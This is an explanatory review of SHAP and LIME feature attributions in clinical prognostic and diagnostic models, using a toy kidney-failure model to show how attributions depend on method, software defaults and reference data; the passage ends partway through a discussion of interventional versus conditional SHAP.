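# SHAP and LIME feature attributions in clinical prognostic and diagnostic models: what they reveal and where they mislead

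## Clinical risk models and what a feature attribution is

SHAP (Shapley additive explanations) and LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) are two methods for explaining the predictions of machine-learning models. Each takes a prediction for one patient, such as a 50% risk of kidney failure, and assigns part of it to each fact the model used about the patient, such as age or a blood test result. Computer scientists published LIME in 2016 and SHAP in 2017, and medical researchers now include one of them, usually SHAP, with many of the risk models they publish. Researchers disagree about whether doctors should rely on the results. In *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026) note that several researchers advise against such explanations in high-stakes settings. They propose instead that whoever supplies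 an explanation should also supply written instructions on what a reader may conclude from it.

### Risk models and black boxes

A clinical prediction model turns facts about a patient into a probability. Diagnostic models estimate the probability that the patient has a condition now, and prognostic models estimate the probability of a later event, such as death within 28 days. *TRIPOD+AI statement* (Collins, Moons and colleagues, 2024), a guideline for reporting such models, gives the Framingham score for cardiovascular disease and FRAX for osteoporotic fractures as well-known examples. It calls a model's inputs predictors, but papers on SHAP and LIME usually call them features.

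Many older models are simple enough to check by hand. A logistic regression has one coefficient per feature, and a small decision tree is a flowchart. *A Survey on Human-Centered Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (2025) describes both as easy for a person to trace, and notes that researchers regard random forests and boosted trees as black boxes.

A model can be a black box even when nobody keeps it secret. A boosted-tree model consists of many small decision trees, often hundreds, each fitted to the errors left by the trees before it. Anyone can follow a single tree, but the patient's risk comes from the sum of all the trees, and blood pressure may appear in dozens of them with different cut-offs and alongside different features. A neural network passes its inputs through layers of weighted sums, with thousands or millions of weights that have no clinical meaning individually. Collins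 and colleagues observe that such flexible methods typically yield no simple equation, and that sometimes even the list of predictors is unclear.

Discrimination and calibration describe how well a model performs, but they don't explain its predictions. Discrimination is how well the model ranks patients by risk. The usual measure, the AUC or C-statistic, is the chance that a randomly chosen patient who has the outcome gets a higher predicted risk than a randomly chosen patient who does not; 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. The C-index is the equivalent for time-to-event outcomes. Calibration is how well predicted risks match observed rates, so that of 100 patients with a predicted risk of 20%, about 20 have the outcome. A model can have one without the other. For example, halving every risk that a well-calibrated model predicts leaves the ranking and the AUC unchanged but makes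 the predicted risks too low.

Published studies often report how well a model ranks patients but omit its calibration or its performance on outside data. *Artificial Intelligence Models for Mortality and Outcome Prediction* (Mazza, Neri and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 75 studies of patients with sepsis in intensive care. Boosted trees were the main model in 44. The reviewers could extract an AUC or C-statistic from 64 studies, but only 38 reported calibration and only 27 tested the model on outside data. Performance can change considerably on outside data. One model for patients with sepsis-related liver injury had an AUC of 0.88 in one database of intensive-care patients and 0.70 in another.

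### Attributions

An attribution is the number that a method assigns to a feature as its share of a prediction. The share is always relative to something. A blood pressure reading carries no risk by itself, as *Explainable AI for Data-Driven Design of High-Dimensional Predictive Studies* (2026) explains; what may contribute is its departure from a typical value. SHAP therefore starts from a baseline, the average prediction over a set of reference patients, and shares out the difference:

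prediction = baseline + sum of the attributions

Padmanabhan, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable Machine Learning in Healthcare*, a primer for clinical researchers, give an example in which the average risk is 10% and the patient's risk is 15%. Age adds 2 percentage points, blood pressure adds 4, and current medications subtract 1, which together account for the 5-point difference. SHAP calculates such contributions by averaging a feature's effect over many combinations of the other features. LIME fits a simple model, called a surrogate, to the complex model's outputs for invented patients who resemble the real one, and takes the attributions from the surrogate. LIME's attributions don't necessarily add up to the difference between the patient's risk and the average.

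Both methods are post hoc, meaning they are applied from outside the model after it has been trained. *Ten key considerations for developing interpretable risk prediction models* (Zhang, Xu and Smith, 2026) contrasts this with the intrinsic transparency of a logistic regression or a decision tree, where the model is itself the explanation. A post hoc explanation is a separate calculation, so it can describe a good model poorly, and a faithful explanation doesn't mean the model is good.

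A local explanation concerns one patient's prediction. A global explanation summarises many patients, usually by the mean absolute attribution, which is the average size of a feature's attributions, ignoring their plus and minus signs. If the signs were kept, a feature that adds 10 points for half the patients and removes 10 for the other half would average zero. Without the signs, however, the resulting ranking of features does not show whether each one raises or lowers the prediction. It can also rank a feature low when that feature matters a great deal for a small group of patients and not at all for everyone else.

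### A toy model

A made-up model with three features is small enough to check by hand. The features, each either present or absent, are low eGFR (estimated glomerular filtration rate, the standard blood-based measure of kidney function), albuminuria (protein in the urine) and diabetes. The predicted risk of kidney failure starts at 5%. Low eGFR adds 15 percentage points, albuminuria adds 10, and having both adds another 20. Diabetes is in the patient's record but does not affect the prediction.

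| Low eGFR | Albuminuria | Predicted risk, with or without diabetes |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | 5% |
| Yes | No | 20% |
| No | Yes | 15% |
| Yes | Yes | 50% |

The patient has low eGFR, albuminuria and diabetes, so the predicted risk is 5 + 15 + 10 + 20 = 50%.

Even when the model's whole rule is known, each feature's share of the prediction is not obvious. This patient's predicted risk is 50%, which is 45 percentage points above that of someone with neither finding. Low eGFR alone adds 15 points, albuminuria alone adds 10, and the remaining 20 arise only when both are present. Removing low eGFR lowers the risk to 15%, a drop of 35 points, and removing albuminuria instead lowers it to 20%, a drop of 30. These drops add up to 65 points rather than 45 because the joint 20 is counted twice. Any method that produces one number per feature needs a rule for dividing those 20 points, and different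 rules give different attributions for the same patient and model. The attributions also depend on the reference group. If its average predicted risk is 20%, there are 30 points to explain instead of 45.

### How to read the two usual plots

A waterfall plot shows a local explanation. It starts at the baseline and adds one bar per feature, coloured by whether the feature raises or lowers the prediction, until it reaches the patient's predicted value. Padmanabhan and colleagues draw one for a patient in a public heart disease dataset of 1,189 people and 11 features, using a random forest (an average of many decision trees) as the model. Chest pain type lowers this patient's predicted risk by 15 percentage points, and ST slope, which describes part of the heart's electrical trace during exercise, raises it by 14. All the bars sum to about −19 points, which they also express as a risk some 36%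 lower than average. Both figures are correct, since 19 points is 36% of a baseline near 53%, but a reader could easily confuse them. Some waterfall plots use the log-odds scale, on which the bars do not add up in percentage points.

The primer also runs LIME on this patient. ST slope is again strongly positive, at 19 points. But chest pain type, the largest negative item in the SHAP plot, gets only −2, and LIME's largest negative item is the absence of angina during exercise, at −13. The results differ because the two methods calculate different quantities, so a doctor's explanation of why the risk is low would depend on which plot they saw.

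A beeswarm plot summarises attributions across the dataset. Each row is a feature, normally with the largest mean absolute attribution at the top, and each dot is a patient. A dot's horizontal position is the attribution, with zero in the middle and higher risk to the right. Its colour shows the patient's value for that feature, from low to high. In the heart disease data, low values of ST slope lie far to the left and high values far to the right, so the model associates higher values with higher risk. Attributions for fasting blood sugar cluster near zero. Older patients lie mostly to the right but are widely spread. Patients of the same age get different attributions for age, which suggests that its effect in the model depends on other features. The colours show only whether a value is high or low relative to the dataset, so a dot for high cholesterol does not show whether the patient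 takes a statin.

### Four questions a clinician may ask

Suppose a kidney specialist sees the toy patient's predicted risk of 50% with a large attribution for albuminuria beside it. The specialist may want to know what the model used, whether the model is right, what caused the illness, or what to change. These questions are easy to confuse, but each needs its own evidence.

Running a model can show which features it used. Switching the toy patient's diabetes from yes to no leaves the output at 50%, so the model did not use diabetes. Attributions also address which features a model used, but they reveal less about this than they seem to. Günther and colleagues show a case where the plotted attributions for age rise with age, yet the patient's predicted risk falls when age goes up and all else stays fixed. This can happen because the attributions of the other features can change with age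 too. In the paper's hypothetical example, a doctor sees an attribution for age of −0.22 for a 43-year-old patient and zero for a 53-year-old. The doctor would naturally infer that the model would give the younger patient a higher risk if he or she were older, but the attributions don't establish this. To find out how a prediction responds to a feature, one has to change that feature and run the model again.

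Whether the model is right depends on what happens to patients. If only 20 in 100 people like the toy patient go on to kidney failure, the prediction of 50% is badly wrong, but the SHAP attributions will still add up to it perfectly. Judging the model requires measuring its discrimination and calibration in patients who were not used to develop it. Zhang and colleagues discuss a model of *E. coli* infection in intensive care for which SHAP picked out sex, age, sepsis, sedative use and potassium as the main predictors. The list is plausible, but the model's AUC was 0.745, which they call modest for clinical use. Attributions can give grounds for suspicion, but a plausible list of predictors is much weaker evidence that a model is sound. Something is wrong, for example, if a model for detecting pneumonia depends on marks peculiar to one hospital's X-rays, as Padmanabhan and colleagues report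 of one such model.

A feature's role in the model is a poor guide to what caused the patient's illness. Diabetes is a leading cause of kidney disease and may well have caused both the low eGFR and the albuminuria in the toy patient, yet the model does not use it. A feature can also change the prediction without having the same effect on the patient's health. Padmanabhan and colleagues recount the well-known case of a risk model that treated asthma as a sign of lower risk of complications, because patients with asthma usually received aggressive care. An attribution showing that asthma lowered the prediction would have described the model correctly, but it would have been wrong to conclude that asthma protects patients. *Machine Learning Is Not Just for Prediction*, a 2026 review, finds that researchers frequently read important features as causes of disease, sometimes without noticing. Evidence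 about causes has to come from elsewhere, and Zhang and colleagues point to methods that begin with an explicit diagram of what is assumed to affect what.

The question of what to change has the most at stake because treatment follows from it. Deleting albuminuria from the toy patient's record lowers the predicted risk from 50% to 20%, but this changes only the model's input. A drug that clears protein from the urine will lower the patient's real risk only if it also slows the disease, and finding that out requires a trial of the drug. Similarly, sedative use in the *E. coli* model may only mark the sickest patients, in which case withdrawing sedatives would have no effect on infection. Some model developers now state this limit. *Development and validation of interpretable machine learning models*, a 2026 study predicting live births after fertility treatment, warns that a high SHAP importance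 for embryo quality or the woman's age is no evidence that changing it would change the chance of a birth.

### How common the methods are

Use of these methods began to grow rapidly around 2020. *The application of explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) in electronic health record research*, a 2024 review, cites an earlier search that found just five papers from between 2009 and 2019 using post hoc methods that work on any model. A later search, up to 2021, found 71, 90% of them from 2020 onwards.

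How common these methods are depends heavily on the field. In the sepsis review by Mazza and colleagues, 64 of 75 studies used some explainability method, most often SHAP. That share is at the high end, and 69 of the 75 studies used versions of the same MIMIC database, so researchers may have adopted methods from earlier work on the same data. *What Is Missing in Surgical Risk Stratification and Outcome Prediction* (2026) found explainability methods in 56 surgical studies, or 29.5%, and *From chronic kidney disease classification to genuine early prediction* found them in only 16 of 169 kidney studies. *Machine Learning in Palliative Care* found that about half of 121 studies explained their models, with 45 using older rankings of feature importance, nine using SHAP and one using LIME.

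Researchers who use SHAP or LIME mostly use SHAP. *Machine Learning for the Analysis of Healthy Lifestyle Data* found 21 studies with SHAP and one with LIME. LIME is relatively more common in research on detecting depression, where *Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis of Explainable Machine Learning Models* found that 70% of studies used SHAP, 15% used LIME, and another 5% used both. That review focused on explainable models, so its percentages don't represent depression research as a whole. *Explainable Machine Learning Predictive Models for Surgical Site Infections* classed 62 of 98 models of surgical wound infection as black boxes. Of the 47 models with a named explanation method, 27 used SHAP.

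Far fewer studies examine whether the explanations help anyone. Mesinovic and Zhu (2026), in *Clinical XAI*, reviewed 97 studies from 2019 to 2024 and found that only a minority reported any validation involving clinicians. Mazza and colleagues report that explanations in the sepsis literature are typically global feature rankings computed after training, and that few studies connect them to a risk threshold, a treatment decision or anything a clinician did.

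## How LIME explains one patient's prediction

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced LIME in *Why Should I Trust You?* as a way to explain the predictions of any classifier. Their first illustration is a patient whom a model diagnoses with flu. LIME lists sneezing and headache as evidence for the diagnosis and the absence of fatigue as evidence against it, so a doctor can judge whether these are sensible grounds. Ribeiro et al. also expected such lists to expose faulty models, such as one that relies on patients' ID numbers. In one dataset they cite, ID numbers happened to predict the diagnosis in both the training and the validation data.

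LIME assumes that a model too complicated to summarise as a whole may still behave simply for patients who resemble the one in question, much as a short stretch of a curve is nearly straight.

### The algorithm

For a table of patient data, LIME has five steps:

1. Create several thousand synthetic patients by randomly changing the real patient's values.
2. Run the model on each synthetic patient and record the predicted risk.
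3. Weight each synthetic patient by its similarity to the real one.
4. Fit the surrogate, a linear model with few features, to the recorded risks, so that errors on the most similar patients count most.
5. Report the surrogate's coefficients as the attributions.

LIME needs only the model's outputs, so it works with any kind of model. It is also fast. Ribeiro and colleagues explained a prediction from a random forest of 1,000 trees in under three seconds on a laptop. Padmanabhan and colleagues suggest using LIME instead of standard SHAP for large datasets with many features.

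Each of the surrogate's inputs is 1 if the synthetic patient has the real patient's value for that feature, or a value in the same range, and 0 otherwise. A coefficient of 12 points for "age over 70" therefore means that predicted risk is an estimated 12 points higher for synthetic patients over 70 than for younger ones, with the surrogate's other inputs held fixed.

Ribeiro and colleagues define the explanation of patient x as the surrogate g that minimises

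L(f, g, πₓ) + Ω(g)

Here f is the complex model, and g comes from a family of simple models, usually linear ones. L is the loss, which measures how badly g imitates f near x:

L(f, g, πₓ) = Σ πₓ(z) · (f(z) − g(z′))²

The sum runs over the synthetic patients. z is a synthetic patient's actual values and z′ is the same patient in ones and zeros. The weight πₓ(z), called the proximity kernel, is

πₓ(z) = exp(−D(x, z)² / σ²)

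D is the distance between the two patients, and σ is the kernel width. A small σ makes weights fall off quickly with distance. Ω is a penalty on complexity. It is zero if g uses at most K features and infinite otherwise, which caps the length of the explanation.

Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that if the model is strongly non-linear even for inputs close to the patient's, there may be no linear surrogate that is faithful to it. They suggest measuring the surrogate's fit and showing it to the user.

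### Defaults in the software

The objective leaves several choices open, and most users probably accept the software's defaults. According to its documentation, the LIME package for Python by default generates 5,000 synthetic patients and includes at most 10 features per explanation. It also returns the surrogate's R², a measure of fit where 1 is perfect.

By default, the package divides each continuous feature into quartiles of the training data. To create a synthetic patient, it picks a random quartile for each feature and then a value within that quartile. The synthetic patients therefore cover the whole range of the training data instead of clustering around the real patient. The package has an option to sample around the real patient, but in the source code, *lime tabular*, that option has no effect while binning into quartiles is on.

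Only the weights therefore make the explanation local, and their effect is weak. The default kernel width is 0.75 times the square root of the number of features, and the code also takes the square root of the kernel above. A synthetic patient who differs on m of d features therefore gets a weight of exp(−m/(1.125d)). A synthetic patient who matches on every feature gets a weight of 1, while one who differs on every feature still gets 0.41, regardless of the number of features.

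The package draws each feature independently, which produces patients who could not exist. For example, laboratories calculate eGFR largely from creatinine, a waste product in the blood, but LIME can combine a normal creatinine with an eGFR of 12. If a category such as occupation is split into several yes/no columns, some synthetic patients have two occupations and others have none, as Patel (2026) points out in *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*. The model's training data included no such patients, so its predictions for them are largely arbitrary, but the surrogate is still fitted to those predictions.

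### LIME on the toy model

The toy kidney model has four combinations of low eGFR and albuminuria, with risks of 50%, 20%, 15% and 5%. The real patient has both findings. Suppose LIME draws all four combinations equally often and multiplies a synthetic patient's weight by k for each feature that differs from the real patient's. The weights are then 1, k, k and k².

With k = 1, every combination counts equally. The average risk is 35% with low eGFR and 10% without it, so the coefficient for low eGFR is 25 points. The same calculation for albuminuria gives 20 points. The surrogate's starting value is 0%, so it predicts 0 + 25 + 20 = 45% for the patient. The model predicts 50%, and the surrogate falls short because a plain sum cannot reproduce the joint effect of 20 points. Its R² is still 0.91, so a surrogate can fit well overall and be noticeably wrong for the patient whose prediction LIME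 is meant to explain.

With k = 0.25, the patient's own combination of findings dominates the fit. The coefficients rise to 31 and 26 points, and the surrogate predicts 49.2% for this patient, close to the model's 50%. The surrogate fits worse further from the patient, and predicts a risk of −7.8% for someone with neither finding.

LIME's attribution to low eGFR is (35 + 15k)/(1 + k) points, where k is the weight given to its effect without albuminuria (15 points) relative to its effect with albuminuria (35 points). The value of k depends on the software package. In the R package localModel, *gaussian_kernel* weights each synthetic patient by exp(−number of changed features), which makes k about 0.37. DIANNA's *Source code for lime_tabular* sets the kernel width to 25, which makes k almost exactly 1.

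| Setting | k | Low eGFR | Albuminuria | Surrogate's prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights (nearly DIANNA's default) | 1 | 25 | 20 | 45% |
| Python package default, three features | 0.74 | 26.5 | 21.5 | 46.4% |
| localModel | 0.37 | 29.6 | 24.6 | 48.6% |
| Narrow kernel | 0.25 | 31 | 26 | 49.2% |

The model's prediction is 50% in every row, and diabetes, which the model ignores, gets a coefficient of zero. But diabetes still affects the result, because the default width depends on the number of columns. Deleting the diabetes column would lower k from 0.74 to 0.64 and raise the coefficient for low eGFR from 26.5 to 27.2. The R version from tidymodels also uses a different distance measure by default, so a paper that reports "LIME values" without naming the package and its settings leaves out part of the result.

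### What the coefficients measure

With a real model, LIME can only sample the possible combinations. Garreau and von Luxburg (2020), in *Explaining the Explainer*, worked out what its coefficients approach as the sample grows, starting with a simplified version of LIME applied to linear models, where the right answer is known. They proved that each feature's coefficient is proportional to the model's slope for that feature, but with a constant that varies between features, and that features the model does not use get zero. In a model with slopes of 10 and −10 for two features, LIME's coefficients were about 11.4 and −4.1. When they narrowed the kernel width from 1 to 0.53, the second feature disappeared from the explanation. They advise against giving much weight to the size of a coefficient.

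*Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* (2020), by the same two researchers, analyses the default software for nearly any model. When the kernel is wide, their formula gives a feature's coefficient as the average prediction for synthetic patients in the real patient's quartile of that feature minus the average for those in the other three quartiles. This is the k = 1 calculation from the toy model. The Python default comes close to it once a model has many features, since k is already 0.96 with 20. Default LIME is then much less local than its name suggests, because it compares averages over synthetic patients of every kind, most of whom look nothing like the real patient.

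Two patients who share a quartile on every feature therefore get the same explanation, apart from sampling noise, even if the model predicts different risks for them. If the lowest quartile of eGFR runs from 8 to 45, a patient close to dialysis and one with moderate disease could receive identical attributions, while a patient at 46 could receive quite different ones.

The number of bins also matters. Garreau and von Luxburg took a linear model with evenly spread features and a patient near the middle of each. With four bins the coefficients were clearly different from zero, but with five they nearly all vanished, because the average of the middle bin equals the average of the rest. In a non-linear model of wine data, changing the kernel width reversed the sign of a coefficient. They also found misleading artefacts in LIME's explanations of decision trees, which is a concern for medicine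 because many medical models consist of trees.

Turning binning off avoids some of these problems but changes what LIME measures. Patel notes that a coefficient then becomes a slope, which is the change in prediction per standard deviation of the feature. *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations* (2021) proves that a version of LIME without bins gives the same explanation, on average, as SmoothGrad, a method that averages a model's slopes over many slightly altered copies of the input.

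The sign of an attribution can also depend on which model the researchers trained. Salih, Raisi-Estabragh and colleagues (2023), in *A Perspective on Explainable Artificial Intelligence Methods*, trained four models of similar accuracy to identify heart attacks among 1,500 people in the UK Biobank, a large health study. For the same person, alcohol consumption counted towards a heart attack in two models and against it in the other two. LIME may have described all four correctly, since models can reach similar accuracy in different ways. But a doctor who saw the plot for only one model would not know that a similarly accurate model gave alcohol the opposite sign.

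### Attempts to remove the sampling noise

Ribeiro and colleagues called LIME "fairly robust to sampling noise", but later tests found that repeated runs for the same patient often select different features. Using more synthetic patients reduces the noise, but it is hard to say in advance how many are needed. *GLIME* (2023), which proposes its own variant of LIME, proves an upper bound on the number standard LIME needs, and this bound grows exponentially as features are added or the kernel narrows. The bound covers the worst case, and many models will need far fewer.

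*S-LIME* (Zhou, Hooker and Wang, 2021) uses a statistical test to set the number of synthetic patients. The method builds the surrogate one feature at a time, choosing the feature most correlated with what the surrogate has not yet explained. Before accepting a feature, it tests whether that correlation exceeds the next highest by enough that a fresh sample would probably lead to the same choice. If not, it draws more synthetic patients and starts again. A test statistic at half the required value calls for four times the sample. If two features matter equally near the patient, no sample size will separate them, so the user sets an upper limit.

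Zhou and colleagues tested S-LIME on a neural network that predicts sepsis from 25 measurements over 24 hours (600 inputs). They ran LIME and S-LIME 20 times each for two patients and measured the overlap between the lists of five features, where 1 means identical lists. S-LIME, which used up to 100,000 synthetic patients instead of 1,000, raised the overlap from 0.26 to 1.0 for one patient and from 0.18 to 0.78 for the other. But they address only sampling noise, not the choice of settings or the variation between models. They also warn that a linear surrogate with a few features may be unsuitable for such a network, in which case S-LIME would consistently produce the same poor explanation.

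*DLIME* (Zafar and Khan, 2019) uses real patients instead of synthetic ones. It sorts the training patients into clusters, finds the cluster nearest to the patient being explained, and fits the surrogate to the patients in that cluster. No step is random, so ten runs on each of three medical datasets gave identical explanations. This is weaker evidence for DLIME than it seems, because fixing the random seed in ordinary LIME would also make every run identical. Using real patients avoids impossible combinations of features. However, Zafar and Khan used only two clusters per dataset, so a patient's "neighbourhood" was one of two groups, and the hepatitis dataset had only 80 usable patients. They acknowledge that small datasets may make the explanations less accurate.

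According to Zhou and colleagues, OptiLIME chooses a kernel width that balances stability against fidelity, but does not improve stability at a given width. A Bayesian version of LIME reports the uncertainty of its explanation, so readers can at least see when the sample is too small.

### Images and clinical text

LIME treats a scan or a doctor's note much as it treats a table, but the features are parts of the image or words in the note. For a scan, it divides the image into patches of similar pixels, called super-pixels, and greys out random selections of them. *What does LIME really see in images?* (2021) shows that for smooth models, LIME's coefficient for each patch resembles the sum of the integrated gradients of its pixels. The integrated gradients method adds up the model's sensitivity to each pixel along a path from a blank image to the real one. An adaptation of LIME called SurvLIME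 covers models that predict the time until an event.

For text, LIME deletes or masks random words. *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data* (2020) proves that the results are meaningful for linear models and simple decision trees, but clinical notes are long and the models that read them are far more complex. *Why I'm not Answering* (Dhaubhadel et al., 2020) used 100,000 altered copies of each cancer pathology report, 20 times the default for tables, and found that the resulting lists of 40 words were stable.

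In *Challenges in Explaining Pretrained Clinical Text Classifiers*, Miok, Klemen and colleagues (2025) applied LIME to a model that predicts long hospital stays from the discharge summaries of patients with kidney stones. Deleting the top one or two words usually cut the model's confidence sharply, which is evidence that LIME had found words that mattered. Deleting words beyond the top three or four made little further difference, although LIME had listed them too. Many listed words were ones like "and" or "no". Miok and colleagues count these as uninformative, but "no" can reverse the meaning of a finding in a medical note. Splitting text into single words also breaks up terms such as "chronic kidney disease". Miok and colleagues then made 500 versions of an invented note by masking random words. The model still gave a probability above 0.75 of a long stay to 86 of them, some close to gibberish.

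## How SHAP divides a prediction among the patient's features

LIME's attributions depend on settings such as the kernel width and the distance measure. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, called these choices heuristic and replaced them with a rule from game theory. SHAP uses this rule to divide the 20 points that low eGFR and albuminuria jointly add in the toy model. But the rule requires knowing what the model would predict given only some of the patient's features. There are several reasonable ways to calculate that prediction, and they can give quite different attributions for the same patient and model.

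### The Shapley value

Lloyd Shapley published the rule in 1953 as a way to divide what a group of players earns together. Players join the group one at a time, and each receives the amount they add to the group's earnings. This amount depends on who has already joined, so a player's Shapley value is the average of these amounts over all possible orders of joining.

In *Cooperative Games*, Serrano (2007) applies the Shapley value to a parliament of 100 seats in which a law needs 51 votes to pass. Two parties hold 46 seats each, one holds 5, and three hold one each. The party with 5 seats gets a third of the power, the same as each party with 46, because any two of the three largest parties form a majority. The single-seat parties get none, because their votes never change whether a law passes.

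SHAP treats the features as the players and the predicted risk as the earnings. The toy patient has low eGFR, albuminuria and diabetes, and the calculation can start from someone with none of them. Adding low eGFR first raises the risk from 5% to 20%, and adding albuminuria then raises it to 50%, so low eGFR gets 15 points and albuminuria gets 30. In the reverse order, albuminuria gets 10 points and low eGFR gets 35. Diabetes adds nothing in any order. Low eGFR comes before albuminuria in three of the six possible orders of the three features, so the averages are 25 points for low eGFR, 20 for albuminuria and 0 for diabetes. In effect, SHAP splits equally the 20 points that low eGFR and albuminuria add only when both are present.

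The general formula for the attribution of feature i is

φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M!] · [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

M is the number of features, and the sum runs over every set S of features that leaves out i. The value function v(S) is the model's expected output given only the features in S. The factorials give the share of orders in which exactly the features in S come before i. With three features, this share is 1/3 when S is empty, 1/6 when S contains one feature, and 1/3 when S contains both of the others. For low eGFR the sum is 15/3 + 35/6 + 15/6 + 35/3 = 25, as before.

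A single number per feature doesn't show that 20 of the 45 points come from low eGFR and albuminuria occurring together. To report this joint part separately, Lundberg, Erion and colleagues (2019) introduced SHAP interaction values in *Explainable AI for Trees*. In the toy model, these values are 15 points for low eGFR, 10 for albuminuria and 20 for the pair. In the paper's model of deaths over 20 years, interaction values showed that high blood pressure raised the predicted risk more for younger people than for older ones.

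### Why this rule

Shapley proved that only one rule meets four conditions, which Serrano explains. The shares must add up to the total. Two players who contribute the same to every group must get the same share, and a player who never contributes anything must get nothing. If the players take part in two games, their shares in the combined game must be the sum of their shares in each. This additivity condition is convenient for models made of many trees, because one can explain each tree separately and add the results. Serrano considers it more a mathematical convenience than a principle of fairness, but Young showed in 1985 that the same rule follows without it if a player's share depends only on what that player adds to each group.

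Lundberg and Lee restated the result for explanations, with three properties:

- **Local accuracy:** the baseline and the attributions add up to the prediction.
- **Missingness:** a feature that is missing from the input gets zero.
- **Consistency:** if the model changes so that a feature contributes at least as much as before in every combination, its attribution does not fall.

A patient's SHAP values add up to the difference between the baseline and the patient's prediction, a property called local accuracy that LIME lacks. Whatever order the features join in, the total starts at the baseline and ends at the patient's prediction, so the contributions in each order add up to that difference. The SHAP values are the averages of these contributions across orders, so they add up to it too.

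The theorem is a good argument for SHAP over other ways of dividing a prediction, provided that one has already chosen a value function and wants one number per feature. It does not establish that a doctor can use the numbers to answer a clinical question, and later proofs show that they can mislead. For example, Lundberg and Lee's own paper uses an invented sickness score that is 5 for a patient with only fever or only cough, 2 for a patient with both, and 0 for a patient with neither. When they asked people to divide the score of 2 between the symptoms, the answers agreed much better with SHAP than with LIME. SHAP gives each symptom +1, which is the correct average over the two orders, because the symptom added first raises the score by 5 and the second lowers it by 3. But removing this patient's fever would raise the score from 2 to 5, so the positive attribution is a poor guide to how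 the score would change.

### The choice of reference patients

The calculation above compared the toy patient with someone who had none of the three features. If the reference patient instead has albuminuria, but neither low eGFR nor diabetes, the baseline is 15%. Low eGFR raises the risk from 15% to 50% regardless of the order in which the features are added, so it gets 35 points. Albuminuria gets 0 points because both patients have it, whereas it got 20 in the earlier calculation with the same model and toy patient.

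Both sets of attributions are correct. One explains why the patient's risk is higher than a healthy person's, and the other explains why it is higher than that of someone with only albuminuria. In a kidney clinic where most patients have albuminuria, the comparison with a healthy person may be of little use.

Software usually compares the patient with many reference patients and averages the results. Lundberg and colleagues used 200, and the SHAP package's documentation recommends 100 to 1,000. The composition of this group matters as much as its size. *Challenges and Opportunities of Shapley values in a Clinical Context* (Ter-Minassian, Ghalebikesabi and colleagues, 2023) describes a model that depends on the patient's sex and eligibility for surgery. If all the reference patients are men, sex gets an attribution of zero for every man, even though the model treats men and women differently.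 A hospital that used these attributions to check its model for bias would miss that difference.

### Correlated features

With a whole population as reference data, there are two main ways to define the value function. Interventional SHAP keeps the patient's values for the features in S and fills in the rest from the reference patients, regardless of whether the combination makes sense:

v(S) = average of f(patient's values for S, reference patient's values for the rest)

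Conditional SHAP fills in the rest only with values that fit the known ones:

v(S) = average of f over people who share the patient's values for S

Papers often call the interventional version "marginal" and the conditional version "observational". The two agree only when the features are independent of one another, as Sarpong and Commey (2026) observe in their survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, and features in medicine are rarely independent.

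Suppose that, in an extreme population, half the people have low eGFR, albuminuria and diabetes, and the other half have none of them. The risk is 50% in the first group and 5% in the second, so the baseline is 27.5%, and SHAP divides 22.5 percentage points among the toy patient's features.

In interventional SHAP, knowing only that the patient has low eGFR gives an expected risk of 35%. This is the average of the predictions when the albuminuria value is taken from a reference patient who has it (50%) and from one who does not (20%). Knowing only that the patient has albuminuria gives 32.5%. Low eGFR therefore adds 7.5 percentage points if it is added before albuminuria and 17.5 if it is added after, so SHAP assigns it the average, 12.5. Albuminuria gets 10 and diabetes gets 0. However, the calculation uses predictions for people with low eGFR but no albuminuria and for people with albuminuria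 but normal eGFR, and there are no such people in this population.

In conditional SHAP, any one of the three features is enough to show that the patient belongs to the affected half, where everyone's risk is 50%. Whichever feature is added first therefore gets all 22.5 points. Each feature comes first in a third of the orders, so each gets 7.5 points, including diabetes, which the model ignores.

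| Reference data | Value function | Baseline | Low eGFR | Albuminuria | Diabetes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One healthy person | Single reference | 5% | 25 | 20 | 0 |
| One person with albuminuria only | Single reference | 15% | 35 | 0 | 0 |
| Half with all three, half with none | Interventional | 27.5% | 12.5 | 10 | 0 |
| Half with all three, half with none | Conditional | 27.5% | 7.5 | 7.5 | 7.5 |

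Every row adds up to the same 50%, so you can't tell from the sum which method someone used. The conditional attributions depend on which features are on the list. If diabetes were left off, low eGFR and albuminuria would get 11.25 points each, while the interventional figures would stay the same.

Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with the conditional value function. To make it easier to calculate, they then assumed that the features were independent, which turns it into the interventional value function.

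### Linear models

For a linear model, interventional SHAP reduces to a simple formula:

attribution = coefficient × (patient's value − average value in the reference data)

In a linear model, replacing a feature's average value with the patient's own changes the output by the feature's coefficient times the difference between the two values, whatever the other features are. The order in which features are added therefore makes no difference, so there is no need to average over orders. The baseline is the average prediction. Lundberg and Lee's paper gives it as the model's intercept, but then the baseline and the attributions would not generally add up to the prediction.

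Suppose a logistic regression adds 0.05 to the log-odds of death for each year of age, and the patient is 74. If the average age in the reference data is 60, the attribution for age is 0.05 × 14 = +0.7. If the reference data come from a geriatric ward with an average age of 80, the attribution is −0.3. Risk rises with age for every patient in this model, but a reader who sees the −0.3 might conclude that being 74 protects the patient.

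Ter-Minassian and colleagues give a similar example in which a model of cardiovascular disease adds a cholesterol measure to fasting blood sugar. The two features have the same coefficient, but a patient with a value of zero on both gets SHAP values of −0.5 for cholesterol and −1.5 for blood sugar, because average blood sugar is further from zero than average cholesterol. SHAP attributions are therefore no substitute for coefficients, even in a linear model.

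### True to the model or true to the data?

Since 2019 researchers have argued over which value function is right. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, defend the interventional version because they think an explanation should describe what happens to the output when someone sets an input. Typing a different eGFR into a model does not change the albuminuria field. They therefore consider it correct to assume independence, as Lundberg and Lee did for convenience, and warn against "improving" SHAP with better estimates of the conditional expectation. They also object that conditional SHAP can give credit to a feature that the model never uses, as it does with diabetes in the toy model.

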